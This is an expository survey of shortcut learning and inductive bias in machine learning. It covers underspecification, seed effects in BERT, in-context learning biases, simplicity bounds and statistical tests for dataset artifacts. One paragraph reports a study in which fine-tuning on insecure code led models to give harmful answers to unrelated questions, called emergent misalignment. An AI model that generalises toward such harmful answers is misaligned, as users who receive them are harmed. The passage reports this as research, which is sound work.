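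Scorzato argues that a device that detects grue directly would either be less accurate than a color meter and a clock or require the theory to add a new physical quantity for it to detect. It would be less accurate if its region of uncertainty were wide enough to cover both pieces, because that region would also cover possibilities that the original measurement excluded, such as a blue stone. If the theory adds the new quantity, it can't drop the ordinary colors in exchange, because it still has to describe other objects that stay green after *t*.

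With this postulate in place, he defines the "epistemic complexity" of a model *M* as

*C*(*M*) = min length[*P*(*M*′)], taken over all *M*′ equivalent to *M*.

*P*(*M*′) is the set of assumptions in the formulation *M*′. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The second condition blocks the Ξ trick, because in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex region of uncertainty. Scientists should then discard a model if another is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and clearly more accurate or clearly simpler.

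Scorzato's proposal gives a definite reason, based on physics and what people can measure, to treat green and grue differently. It therefore doesn't refute Goodman's claim that the two vocabularies are logically symmetrical. Scorzato aims to describe the choices on which scientists broadly agree, and he says he knows of no counterexample. He does not claim that simpler models are more likely to be true, a claim he thinks would lead back to Hume's problem. Much of the evidence he cites comes from case studies in his own earlier papers, and he accepts that in practice scientists can only estimate a model's complexity.

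It is much less clear that the proposal would help with shortcuts. A reader can identify the dish as directly as the adjective or the negation, so convexity doesn't count against the pizza rule. The two rules are equally accurate on the four labels, but the pizza rule needs only one feature and the sentiment rule needs two, so the proposal would probably favor the pizza rule based on the reviews alone. Scorzato could reply that a model should also cover other evidence, including how English speakers use the word "positive". That evidence might reverse the result, but the four labels don't contain it.

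### Buckner's deeper riddle

The answers so far mostly assume that people can recognize the predicates worth projecting. Buckner questions this assumption using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give answers that look absurd to people. In a famous case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to see, and a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

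Researchers at first suspected that the networks had learned random noise in their training data. Buckner cites experiments from 2019 that suggest otherwise. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks still classified new, natural images well. When they removed the features that made networks easy to fool from the training data, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. At least some of these features therefore predict the labels of new photographs, even though people can't perceive them.

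Buckner calls the result a deeper riddle of induction. Quine gave a practical reason to trust our sense of similarity, but he did not rule out projectible predicates outside it. He expected mature sciences to abandon that sense gradually. A network might therefore begin from different features and predict better than people do. Buckner's example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. When it first entered an international competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such systems may depend on complicated patterns, spread across the whole protein, that humans can't grasp.

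Buckner does not conclude that science should accept every feature that predicts well, because some may be artifacts, meaning products of the method used to observe or process the data. A lens flare in a photograph is a good indicator of where the light was, but it isn't an object in the scene. Buckner used to get a visual migraine on one cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickered through the trees of a particular forest. During his time there, the migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

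On the other hand, a feature isn't an artifact just because humans can't detect it. Some birds have an extra type of color receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. Photographers often try to avoid lens flares, but the director J.J. Abrams deliberately put them in a *Star Trek* film.

Buckner suggests classifying these features by how they arise, checking whether very different learning methods find the same ones, and testing what happens when someone changes them. Treating the migraine, for example, would not alter the forest. If scientists could change one of the patterns in a protein and reliably produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. He allows that this last test may be too strict for some sciences, which might accept a pattern that holds across many situations.

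The test works well in the hospital example because removing the metal token does not change the patient's lungs. For the reviews, the result depends on the task. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" keeps the correct label the same if the task is to classify sentiment, but changes it if the task is to sort by dish.

Whether an imperceptible feature can belong to the intended rule also depends on the task. People who want to predict protein folds may accept any feature that predicts them reliably. The panda example is harder because the same photographs and labels are compatible with two meanings of "panda". If the word means an animal that looks like a panda to people, a pattern that no one can see is at best a useful clue. If it means the species, the annotators may be willing to defer to evidence they can't perceive, such as the animal's DNA.

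## How a learner's own preferences choose among the rules

Sixteen rules fit the four labeled reviews, but a program trained on those reviews learns only one. Researchers call whatever selects that rule the learner's inductive bias. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines inductive biases as a learner's preferences among the functions that fit its training set. A bias can rule out some functions or just make some more likely than others. A learner "prefers" a rule only in the sense that training tends to produce it.

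### Where the preferences come from

One source of a learner's preferences is its architecture, or design. A very simple learner might give each of the features A, N and P a weight, add up the weights of the features present in a review, and answer "positive" if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights produces the sentiment rule, because negation has opposite effects on "good" and "bad". Many choices fit the four labels, but in all of them the weight for pizza is positive and larger in size than either of the other two, so this learner has to depend on the dish, whichever rule people intended it to learn.

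Another source is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Suppose a learner has two inputs. The input *p* is 1 for pizza and −1 for sushi, and *q* is 1 for praise and −1 for a complaint. The learner computes the score *up* + *vq*, where *u* and *v* are its weights, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Training should bring the score to 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. In the four labeled reviews, *p* and *q* both equal this target, so the squared error on each review is

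(*u* + *v* − 1)².

Any weights *u* and *v* that add up to 1 fit the labeled reviews perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the error. Here it always changes *u* and *v* by the same amount, so *u* − *v* keeps its starting value. In the four unlabeled reviews *q* = −*p*, so the score is (*u* − *v*)*p*. The learner will follow the dish on those reviews if *u* was larger at the start, and the sentiment if *v* was larger. A different optimiser might start both weights at zero and adjust one at a time until the error stops falling. It would give all the weight to whichever feature it adjusted first.

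Engineers usually start training from random weights. The random seed, a number that sets the computer's random choices, then determines which rule the learner follows.

Pretraining can also create a preference. Engineers first train a network on a lot of other data, usually text, and then fine-tune it by continuing its training on labeled examples of a particular task. Suppose pretraining makes sentiment more prominent inside the network, so that *q* is 2 or −2 instead of 1 or −1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent now ends at *u* = 1/5 and *v* = 2/5. Sentiment contributes four fifths of the score on the labeled reviews, and the learner follows it on all other reviews, although the labels have not changed.

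These influences are harder to separate in a real network. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, attribute good generalization mostly to architecture, noting that networks can still generalize well when researchers remove the randomness from the optimiser or even train without gradients. This evidence mostly concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data. The random seed can matter much more on other inputs.

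### Underspecified pipelines

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the average number of days that person stays infectious. At first, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate

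β − 1/*D*.

Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5 percent with the second. A program that fits the model to early data can return either pair, depending on its starting value of *D*. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

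D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the test score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. A system that uses the ink will do better on photographs from those doctors, so picking the system with the best test score favors the shortcut. In an underspecified pipeline, a rule without the shortcut scores just as well, but nothing in the pipeline favors that rule.

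Their main language experiment used BERT, a widely used network for processing text. They pretrained it five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five versions 20 times on each of two tasks. This gave 100 systems per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. All 100 systems did this about equally well, and their ratings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings.

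The researchers then tested the systems for gender stereotypes. They subtracted each system's similarity rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking" from its rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for other professions and checked whether the difference correlated with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 in some systems and 0.7 in others.

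The other task was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type. Test performance was only weakly related to stereotyping, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, so an engineer could not have found the less stereotyped systems by choosing those with the best test scores. The correlation with employment statistics was positive in every system, so the seed affected the strength of the shortcut but didn't reverse it.

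D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in image recognition. Across fifty networks that differed only in their random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Ten systems for detecting eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set.

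### One hundred runs on the same data

In an earlier experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a multi-genre natural language inference dataset. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary new examples, two runs gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average.

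The researchers then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to catch systems that answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. HANS combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so random guessing is right half the time.

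| Test | Example (premise / hypothesis) | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | varied | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Added prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
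| Passive sentence | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Scores on the ordinary test barely predicted which runs would handle swapped subjects and objects, and even the best run did only modestly better than guessing on those sentences. But the seed had little effect on the passive sentences, where every run failed almost completely. Together, the network, its pretraining and the MNLI examples biased the runs toward word overlap, and the seed determined how far each run departed from it.

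McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights give similarly low training error, so small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this, in which the runs that did relatively well on the overlap examples and the runs that failed lie in separate "basins". Roughly, this means that moving gradually from the weights of one group to those of the other raises the error along the way. The two groups therefore seem to have found different solutions, not noisy versions of the same one.

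Seeds can matter in pretraining too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared models from 266 pretraining seeds, all with nearly the same error on held-out pretraining data. After fine-tuning, the models varied in how well they generalized. In a test that paired each of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds, the pretraining seed explained most of the variation.

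A pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the researchers tried every combination of starting weights and data order from ten seeds. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another seed's data order, or its data order with another seed's starting weights, so good generalization depended on the particular combination. Researchers rarely make such comparisons with large models because repeated fine-tuning is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out.

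### Learning to prefer linguistic features

MNLI allows a shortcut by accident, but Warstadt and colleagues made their training data ambiguous on purpose. They built 20 tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", and every sentence labeled 0 has neither property. Each test sentence has only one of the two properties. A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

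The researchers used RoBERTa, a network closely related to BERT. They pretrained twelve versions, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They first checked that the models could learn each feature when nothing else predicted the label. Most learned them almost perfectly, but the versions with the least pretraining had trouble with two of the linguistic features. The researchers left out the results of models that failed these checks.

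On the ambiguous tasks, all the versions trained on up to 1 billion words tended to use surface features. Only the public version preferred linguistic features fairly regularly, and even it often used the surface feature. Learning to detect a linguistic feature therefore took much less text than learning to prefer it.

The team also measured how much evidence would change each preference. They replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training sentences with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words mostly switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, and models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words mostly switched between 0.3 and 1 percent. The models pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely. In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, the public version needed only 10 such sentences among 10,000 to switch.

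The public version was also trained on news and web text, so it differs from the others in more than the amount of pretraining. The gradual change among the smaller versions is better evidence that the amount matters. The experiment also assumes that the linguistic feature is the intended one. If someone wanted to find sentences that contain "the", the extra pretraining would make the model more likely to learn the wrong rule from the ambiguous data.

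A model's preference between rules can shift back and forth during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning language models on insecure computer code, starting from versions saved at different stages of pretraining. The code examples fit a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a much broader one, to behave badly in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model learns something like the broader rule and starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same fine-tuning made some versions more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining. The paper conjectures that the internal representations behind this generalization may suddenly break or recover.

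### Prompts that fit two features

People can also give a language model a task without changing its weights, by putting a few labeled examples in its prompt, the text it responds to. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used prompts with 16 examples that fit two features equally well. In one version, which closely resembles the pizza reviews, the eight examples labeled 1 are positive movie reviews and the eight labeled 0 are negative restaurant reviews. The researchers then asked the model to label 1,200 inputs on which the two features disagree.

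They tested two versions of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI: the original "davinci" and "text-davinci-002", which had additional training to follow instructions. Both generally favored sentiment over the topic, the review's length, its final punctuation mark or the presence of words such as "food". On a task about toxic comments, they had no clear preference between toxicity and features such as the religion mentioned.

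The two models differed sharply on natural language inference. The table shows how often each model followed an alternative feature when that feature conflicted with the entailment label. A rate of 50 percent would mean no preference.

| Alternative feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government or fiction text | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
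| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Text-davinci-002 would better suit a user who wanted to label entailment, and davinci one who wanted to sort texts by genre. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't show that instruction training caused the difference.

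A strong preference can override the labels. In another test, Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples in the prompt with ones that fit only the alternative feature, so a rule based on the usual feature, such as sentiment or entailment, would get eight wrong. Averaged over tasks, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature 51.6 percent of the time, up from 30.5 percent, but still gave the usual answer in almost half the cases. The counting argument assumes that a learner keeps only rules that fit the data, and a prompted model need not work that way. Si and colleagues suggest that the model may partly be recognizing a familiar task instead of working out a rule from the examples.

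Familiar names for the labels could help more than extra evidence. When the researchers replaced 1 and 0 with words related to genre, text-davinci-002 separated government text from fiction 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent after they changed half of the examples. But label words did not help with word overlap, which isn't a common way to classify text. Written instructions raised text-davinci-002's use of the alternative features by 24.2 points on average but slightly reduced davinci's.

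Ambiguous examples still cause trouble for models newer than these versions of GPT-3. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The models had to infer a relation, such as how a particular person is connected to a company, from two, four or eight examples. An example that pairs a company with its founder can fit more than one relation, because the founder may also run the company. The models were more accurate when the examples identified the relation than when they saw the same number of ambiguous examples, and the gap generally grew with more examples.

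### Is a preference for simplicity enough?

Goldblum and colleagues are optimistic about the whole problem. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorem has little relevance in practice because it counts all possible labelings equally, and almost all of those look random. At most 1 in 512 strings of a given length has a description 10 bits shorter than the string. But when they used trained networks to compress the real labels of several image and tabular datasets, most came out far smaller than random labels could.

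They then argue that neural networks prefer simple patterns too. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel for each column. A small network designed for photographs learned to predict the labels well, even though these images had none of the structure of a photograph. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions preferred simple sequences more strongly. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights favored simple sequences, so this preference can't come only from training data.

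A mathematical guarantee connects simplicity to accuracy. Let *K* be the length in bits of a rule's shortest description, in a suitable code. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

*R* ≤ *R*₀ + √( (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* ),

where *R*₀ is the rule's error on *n* training examples and *R* is its error on new examples from the same source. A learner can therefore choose from an enormous class of rules and still predict well, as long as it finds a short rule that fits.

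A preference for simple rules is a good answer to part of the problem. A rule that follows sentiment everywhere except in "The sushi was not bad" needs a longer description than the sentiment rule in any ordinary language, so this preference helps eliminate it. The preference also helps explain why the same kinds of network work on so many different tasks.

The same preference favors the pizza rule. Suppose the pizza rule takes 10 bits to describe, the sentiment rule takes 20, and both fit 10,000 reviews from the website that publishes only four sentences. With δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees an error of at most 2.2 percent for the pizza rule and 2.9 percent for the sentiment rule. Both guarantees are correct for that website, but the pizza rule gets all four of the other reviews wrong. Goldblum and colleagues recognize this limit by distinguishing problems that a learner can't solve from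 test inputs outside the training distribution. They also cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn shortcuts that generalize poorly on some problems with recursive structure.

Simplicity can favor the intended rule if the data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut. In the compression argument, the total description of the labels includes the rule and corrections for its mistakes. If there are no exceptions, the shorter rule always gives the shorter total description. If 100 of the 10,000 reviews break the link between dish and sentiment, listing those exceptions takes about 800 bits, so the sentiment rule gives a shorter total description unless it is more than 800 bits longer than the pizza rule. Ten exceptions take about 110 bits, which is still enough to favor the sentiment rule but might not be enough to favor a bird's shape over its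 background.

It is also unclear whether trained networks choose the rule with the shortest description. A program that looks for the word "the" is much shorter than one that finds a sentence's main verb, yet the public version of RoBERTa usually followed the linguistic feature in tasks of this kind. Many of the models with less pretraining could detect the same linguistic features and still preferred the surface ones, which weakens the explanation that grammatical features have short descriptions for a network that already represents grammar. GPT-3's preference for sentiment over final punctuation is also hard to explain by program length, because checking the last character of a review takes a very short program.

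Familiarity may be a better explanation. Pretraining on human writing exposes a network to the categories people commonly use, much as Goodman's entrenchment depends on past use. Those categories will often include the intended one, so a few ambiguous examples can be enough for a common task such as judging sentiment. The same preference is a problem for someone who intends a less common task. When Si and colleagues tried to make text-davinci-002 classify reviews by their final punctuation, it kept following sentiment even after they added instructions or examples that contradicted the sentiment rule.

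## The claim that every single-word correlation is an artifact

A learner's inductive biases always select some rule, but not necessarily the intended one. Another approach is to rule out certain features in advance. Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. If they are right, a researcher can look for artifacts just by counting words, without first guessing which ones might mislead a system.

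### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, 0 and 1, this means that

*p*(*y* | *x*_*i*) = 1/2 for every feature *x*_*i*,

where the left side is the probability that an example has label 1 if it contains the feature. With three labels, each would have probability 1/3. The name alludes to the idea of competence in linguistics, since people can understand almost any well-formed sentence in their native language.

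The eight reviews form a competency problem if they are equally common and their labels follow sentiment. Of the four that contain "good", two are positive and two are negative. The reviews with "bad", the negated reviews, the plain reviews, and the reviews of each dish split the same way. In the smaller dataset of four labeled reviews, only the dish, which is the shortcut, breaks the condition.

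The argument for the condition starts from composition, the way a sentence's meaning depends on how its parts combine. "Amazing" expresses praise in "an amazing film" but not in "an amazing waste of two hours", and negation, metaphor or sarcasm can change what almost any word contributes. A competent reader therefore doesn't label a review from one word. Gardner and colleagues argue that a system that can do so has learned something "extra-linguistic", such as how often reviewers use the word for praise, rather than how words combine. They consider this view of language uncontroversial but think people underestimate what it implies for datasets.

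Context can reverse the meaning of "amazing" even if nine out of ten reviews that contain the word are positive, so composition alone doesn't imply an even split between positive and negative reviews. The rest of the argument depends on what the data are for. Gardner and colleagues accept that a movie review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive, and that a system built to classify real reviews accurately should use this correlation. But they call the word a red herring that researchers must control for if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Otherwise, a system could score well by looking only for "amazing" and ignoring the rest of the review.

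Teachers face a similar problem when they write true-or-false questions about a text. Most everyday statements with "always" may well be false. But a teacher who wants to test whether pupils read the text will still include some true ones, because otherwise pupils could just mark every statement with "always" as false.

Many researchers already accepted that in natural language inference, a single word such as "cat", "sleeping" or even "not" should not reveal the label. Gardner and colleagues extend this condition to sentiment and language understanding in general. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, adopt it only for inference and detecting duplicate questions, where they think it is relatively uncontroversial.

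### How selective sampling creates a correlation

Even if a task satisfies the condition, a dataset for it may not. Gardner and colleagues model this with a person who draws examples from an unbiased source, where the condition holds. If an example contains a certain feature and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. They keep all other examples. For instance, someone who finds it odd to see "amazing" in a negative review might discard some of these reviews.

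Gardner and colleagues use the model as a rough description of the outcome of many influences, including social prejudice, the wording of the instructions and the frequency of words in the source material. They don't claim that annotators really work this way.

Let *f* be the share of examples in the unbiased source that contain the feature. Half of these have label 1, so a single draw has both the feature and label 1 with probability *f*/2. The person rejects a draw with probability *fr*/2 and then starts again with the same chances. If *J* is the probability that the example they finally keep has the feature and label 1, then

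*J* = *f*/2 + (*fr*/2)*J*, so *J* = *f*/(2 − *fr*).

Let *M* be the probability that the example they keep has the feature, whatever its label. It includes the examples with label 0 that escape rejection:

*M* = *f*/2 + *f*(1 − *r*)/2 + (*fr*/2)*M*, so *M* = *f*(2 − *r*)/(2 − *fr*).

Dividing *J* by *M* gives the probability of label 1 among the examples with the feature:

*p* = 1/(2 − *r*).

The frequency *f* cancels out, so the same rejection rate distorts rare and common words equally. Counting reviews gives the same answer. Suppose 200 reviews contain "amazing" and half of them are positive. If *r* = 0.2, the person rejects 20 of the 100 negative reviews. Of the 180 that remain, 100, or 55.6 percent, are positive.

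Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct this. In a sample with *n* occurrences of the feature, the observed share of label 1 has mean 1/(2 − *r*) and variance

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)²*n*).

The extra square around the fraction in the paper's formula must be a mistake, because without any rejection the variance should be 1/(4*n*), as it is for the share of heads in *n* fair coin tosses. As *n* grows, the variance shrinks but the mean stays the same, so more data gives a more precise measurement of a biased share. A random test set from the same process has the same bias. A system that follows the word "amazing" therefore does better than chance on the test reviews that contain it, but would lose this advantage on the unbiased source.

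Using more annotators helps if their biases differ. One person may avoid "amazing" in negative reviews and another in positive ones, and these habits tend to cancel out when a dataset combines their work. Gardner and colleagues point out that habits all annotators share will not cancel.

### A statistical test for artifacts

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share of a label with the share they would expect without bias. If *p̂* is the observed share among *n* occurrences of a word, and *p*₀ is the expected share, they compute

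*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* ).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so *z* is the observed deviation in multiples of that size. A single test at the 0.01 significance level requires a *z* above about 2.33. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and testing each one at that level would let hundreds pass by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide 0.01 by 28,000, a standard and very cautious correction that raises the threshold to about 4.96.

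For a task with two labels, we can put the biased share 1/(2 − *r*) into this formula and solve for the number of occurrences at which *z* should reach the threshold:

*n* = (4.96 × (2 − *r*)/*r*)².

| Rejection probability *r* | Share of occurrences with label 1 | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | about 220 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | about 8,900 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | about 241,000 |

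With exactly this many occurrences, the test has roughly an even chance of detecting the bias, because the observed share is about equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. The table also shows why a larger dataset tends to have more detectable artifacts even if its annotators are no more biased. When Gardner and colleagues drew a random 24 percent of SNLI, the test flagged far fewer words than in the full dataset.

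The word "nobody" in SNLI is an extreme case. Serrano and colleagues count 2,368 training examples that contain it and have the label "contradiction", and only 13 with any other label. The observed share is 99.5 percent, and with three labels the expected share is 1/3, so

*z* = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / √( (1/3)(2/3)/2,381 ) ≈ 68.

If we extend the sampling model to three labels and assume that the person rejects "entailment" and "neutral" equally often, the person would have to reject about 99.7 percent of the examples containing "nobody" that have either of those labels.

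Most artifacts are much weaker than this. Earlier studies, including the one by Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of *p̂* divided by the label's overall share. In a dataset with equally common labels, this gives the same order as ranking the words by *p̂* alone. A word that appears once, in a contradiction, then ranks at the top even though its *z* is only 1.4, so researchers had to set an arbitrary minimum number of occurrences. A word that appears 40,000 times and has one label in 36 percent of cases has a *z* of about 11, although it hardly helps predict the label.

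A high *z* is therefore strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation itself may be weak. In SNLI, the words with the highest values for the neutral label are "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment is "there". An analysis that looked only for extreme shares would miss them. Gardner and colleagues consider such words important because a system might give them too much weight, even though none is a reliable shortcut on its own.

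### Whether trained models use these words

To check this, Gardner and colleagues gave trained networks inputs containing a single word. They used ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. They assigned each word to the label for which it had the highest *z*, then compared the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest for each label. They tested each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability the network gave the label.

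| Training data | Label | Difference between high-*z* and low-*z* words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 points |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 points |

The networks had thus learned to associate these words with the labels. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller for RTE because that dataset is much smaller, though the two networks also differ. They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural. They chose them because swapping words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense, but they accept that a network may treat a word differently in context. Given a single word, it may rely on associations that would matter little in a full sentence.

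Gardner and colleagues found further support in a part of SNLI that other researchers had classified as ambiguous, which roughly means that a network's predictions on those examples varied a lot during training. Earlier work had shown that networks trained on this part generalize better than networks trained on the full dataset. Gardner and colleagues balanced its labels and found far fewer artifacts in it than in a random sample of the same size. This fits their view that single-word correlations do harm, but the ambiguous examples may also be harder or more varied, and either could explain the better generalization.

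In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested features in complete sentences. They had a language model remove a feature from an example without changing the correct label, and a second model checked the edit. If a network's probability for the label associated with that feature then fell, they concluded that the network had been using the feature. They audited 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

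Of ten MNLI features tested, including word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and the hypothesis's length, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither network used the pattern of a premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", although it was one of the strongest correlations. The odds of the associated label were ten times higher with this pattern than without it.

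For sentiment, the same method found that BERT used none of the five features Ravuru and Srivastava could test on one set of movie reviews and none of the eight on another. The average changes in probability were below one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because in their view sentiment words correlate with the label by expressing what the task measures. But their edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost one word of praise presumably still contained other praise. The result, which comes from a single training run, shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it doesn't show that BERT can recognize when context reverses their meaning.

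### Editing examples

Researchers often try to remove artifacts by making small changes to existing examples and labeling the results. Gardner and colleagues ask when the edited examples will satisfy the uniformity condition. Take all the edited examples that contain a certain feature, and let *q* be the share of them that had label 1 before the edit. If the edit reverses the label with probability *s*, regardless of what the label was, the new share is

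*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s* = 1/2 + (*q* − 1/2)(1 − 2*s*).

When *s* = 1/2, the new share is 1/2 for any *q*. For example, suppose 90 percent of the reviews that contain "amazing" after the edit were positive before it. If the edits reverse half of the labels, 50 percent of these reviews are now positive. If they reverse none, the share stays at 90 percent, and if they reverse all, it falls to 10 percent, an equally strong correlation in the opposite direction.

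The new share is also 1/2 if *q* was already 1/2. This happens if the original data were unbiased, in which case there was nothing to correct, or if none of the edited examples contained the feature before the edit. For the second case to hold for every feature, an editor would have to replace every word, which would no longer be a small change. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the only practical option is to reverse the label about half the time. They first published a different condition but corrected it after Sarthak Jain pointed out an error in their proof.

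The result assumes that features, edits and changes of label are independent of one another. People editing text can easily violate this assumption. Suppose someone starts with equal numbers of the eight reviews and reverses each label by changing one word.

| Original | Label | Edited version | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| was good | positive | was bad | negative |
| was not bad | positive | was bad | negative |
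| was bad | negative | was good | positive |
| was not good | negative | was good | positive |

The original reviews had no single-feature correlations, but in the edited ones "good" is always positive and "bad" is always negative. Each edit is reasonable on its own, but the choice of word to change depends on the label. Gardner and colleagues say people can't realistically meet the independence assumptions when they edit language. They therefore treat the result as a guideline that editors should reverse the label about half the time, avoid linking reversals to particular words, and test the edited data for new artifacts.

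They compared this guideline with edits to two existing datasets. BoolQ pairs passages with yes-or-no questions, and IMDb contains movie reviews labeled by sentiment. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made the edits for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, changing test examples slightly, typically in ways that changed the correct label. They wanted to test whether a system responds correctly when a small change matters, so it made sense to reverse most of the labels.

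For each word in the edited BoolQ questions, Gardner and colleagues estimated how often the edits had reversed the label. The median was 0.429, close to the recommended half. By the formula above, that rate would shrink a deviation of 20 percentage points to about 3. Many words in the original questions were noticeably more common with one answer than the other, but almost none in the edited questions were. In IMDb, where the edits always reversed the label, the correlations were about as strong as before.

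An edited IMDb review suggests why. The original says a film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience", and the edited version says it "creates a deep connection". The editor also changed the description of the film's premise from "promising" to "perfect", and of its gags from "copious" to "hilarious". Making a negative review positive in this way removes negative words and adds positive ones, so words of praise still correlate with positive labels.

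The comparison covers only two datasets, which also differ in task and text length. The edited sets are small, so an artifact can go undetected. A word that appears 100 times must appear with the same label at least 60 times to reach a *z* of 2, the threshold in this comparison. The BoolQ result shows that strong correlations became rarer, but it doesn't rule out weak ones.

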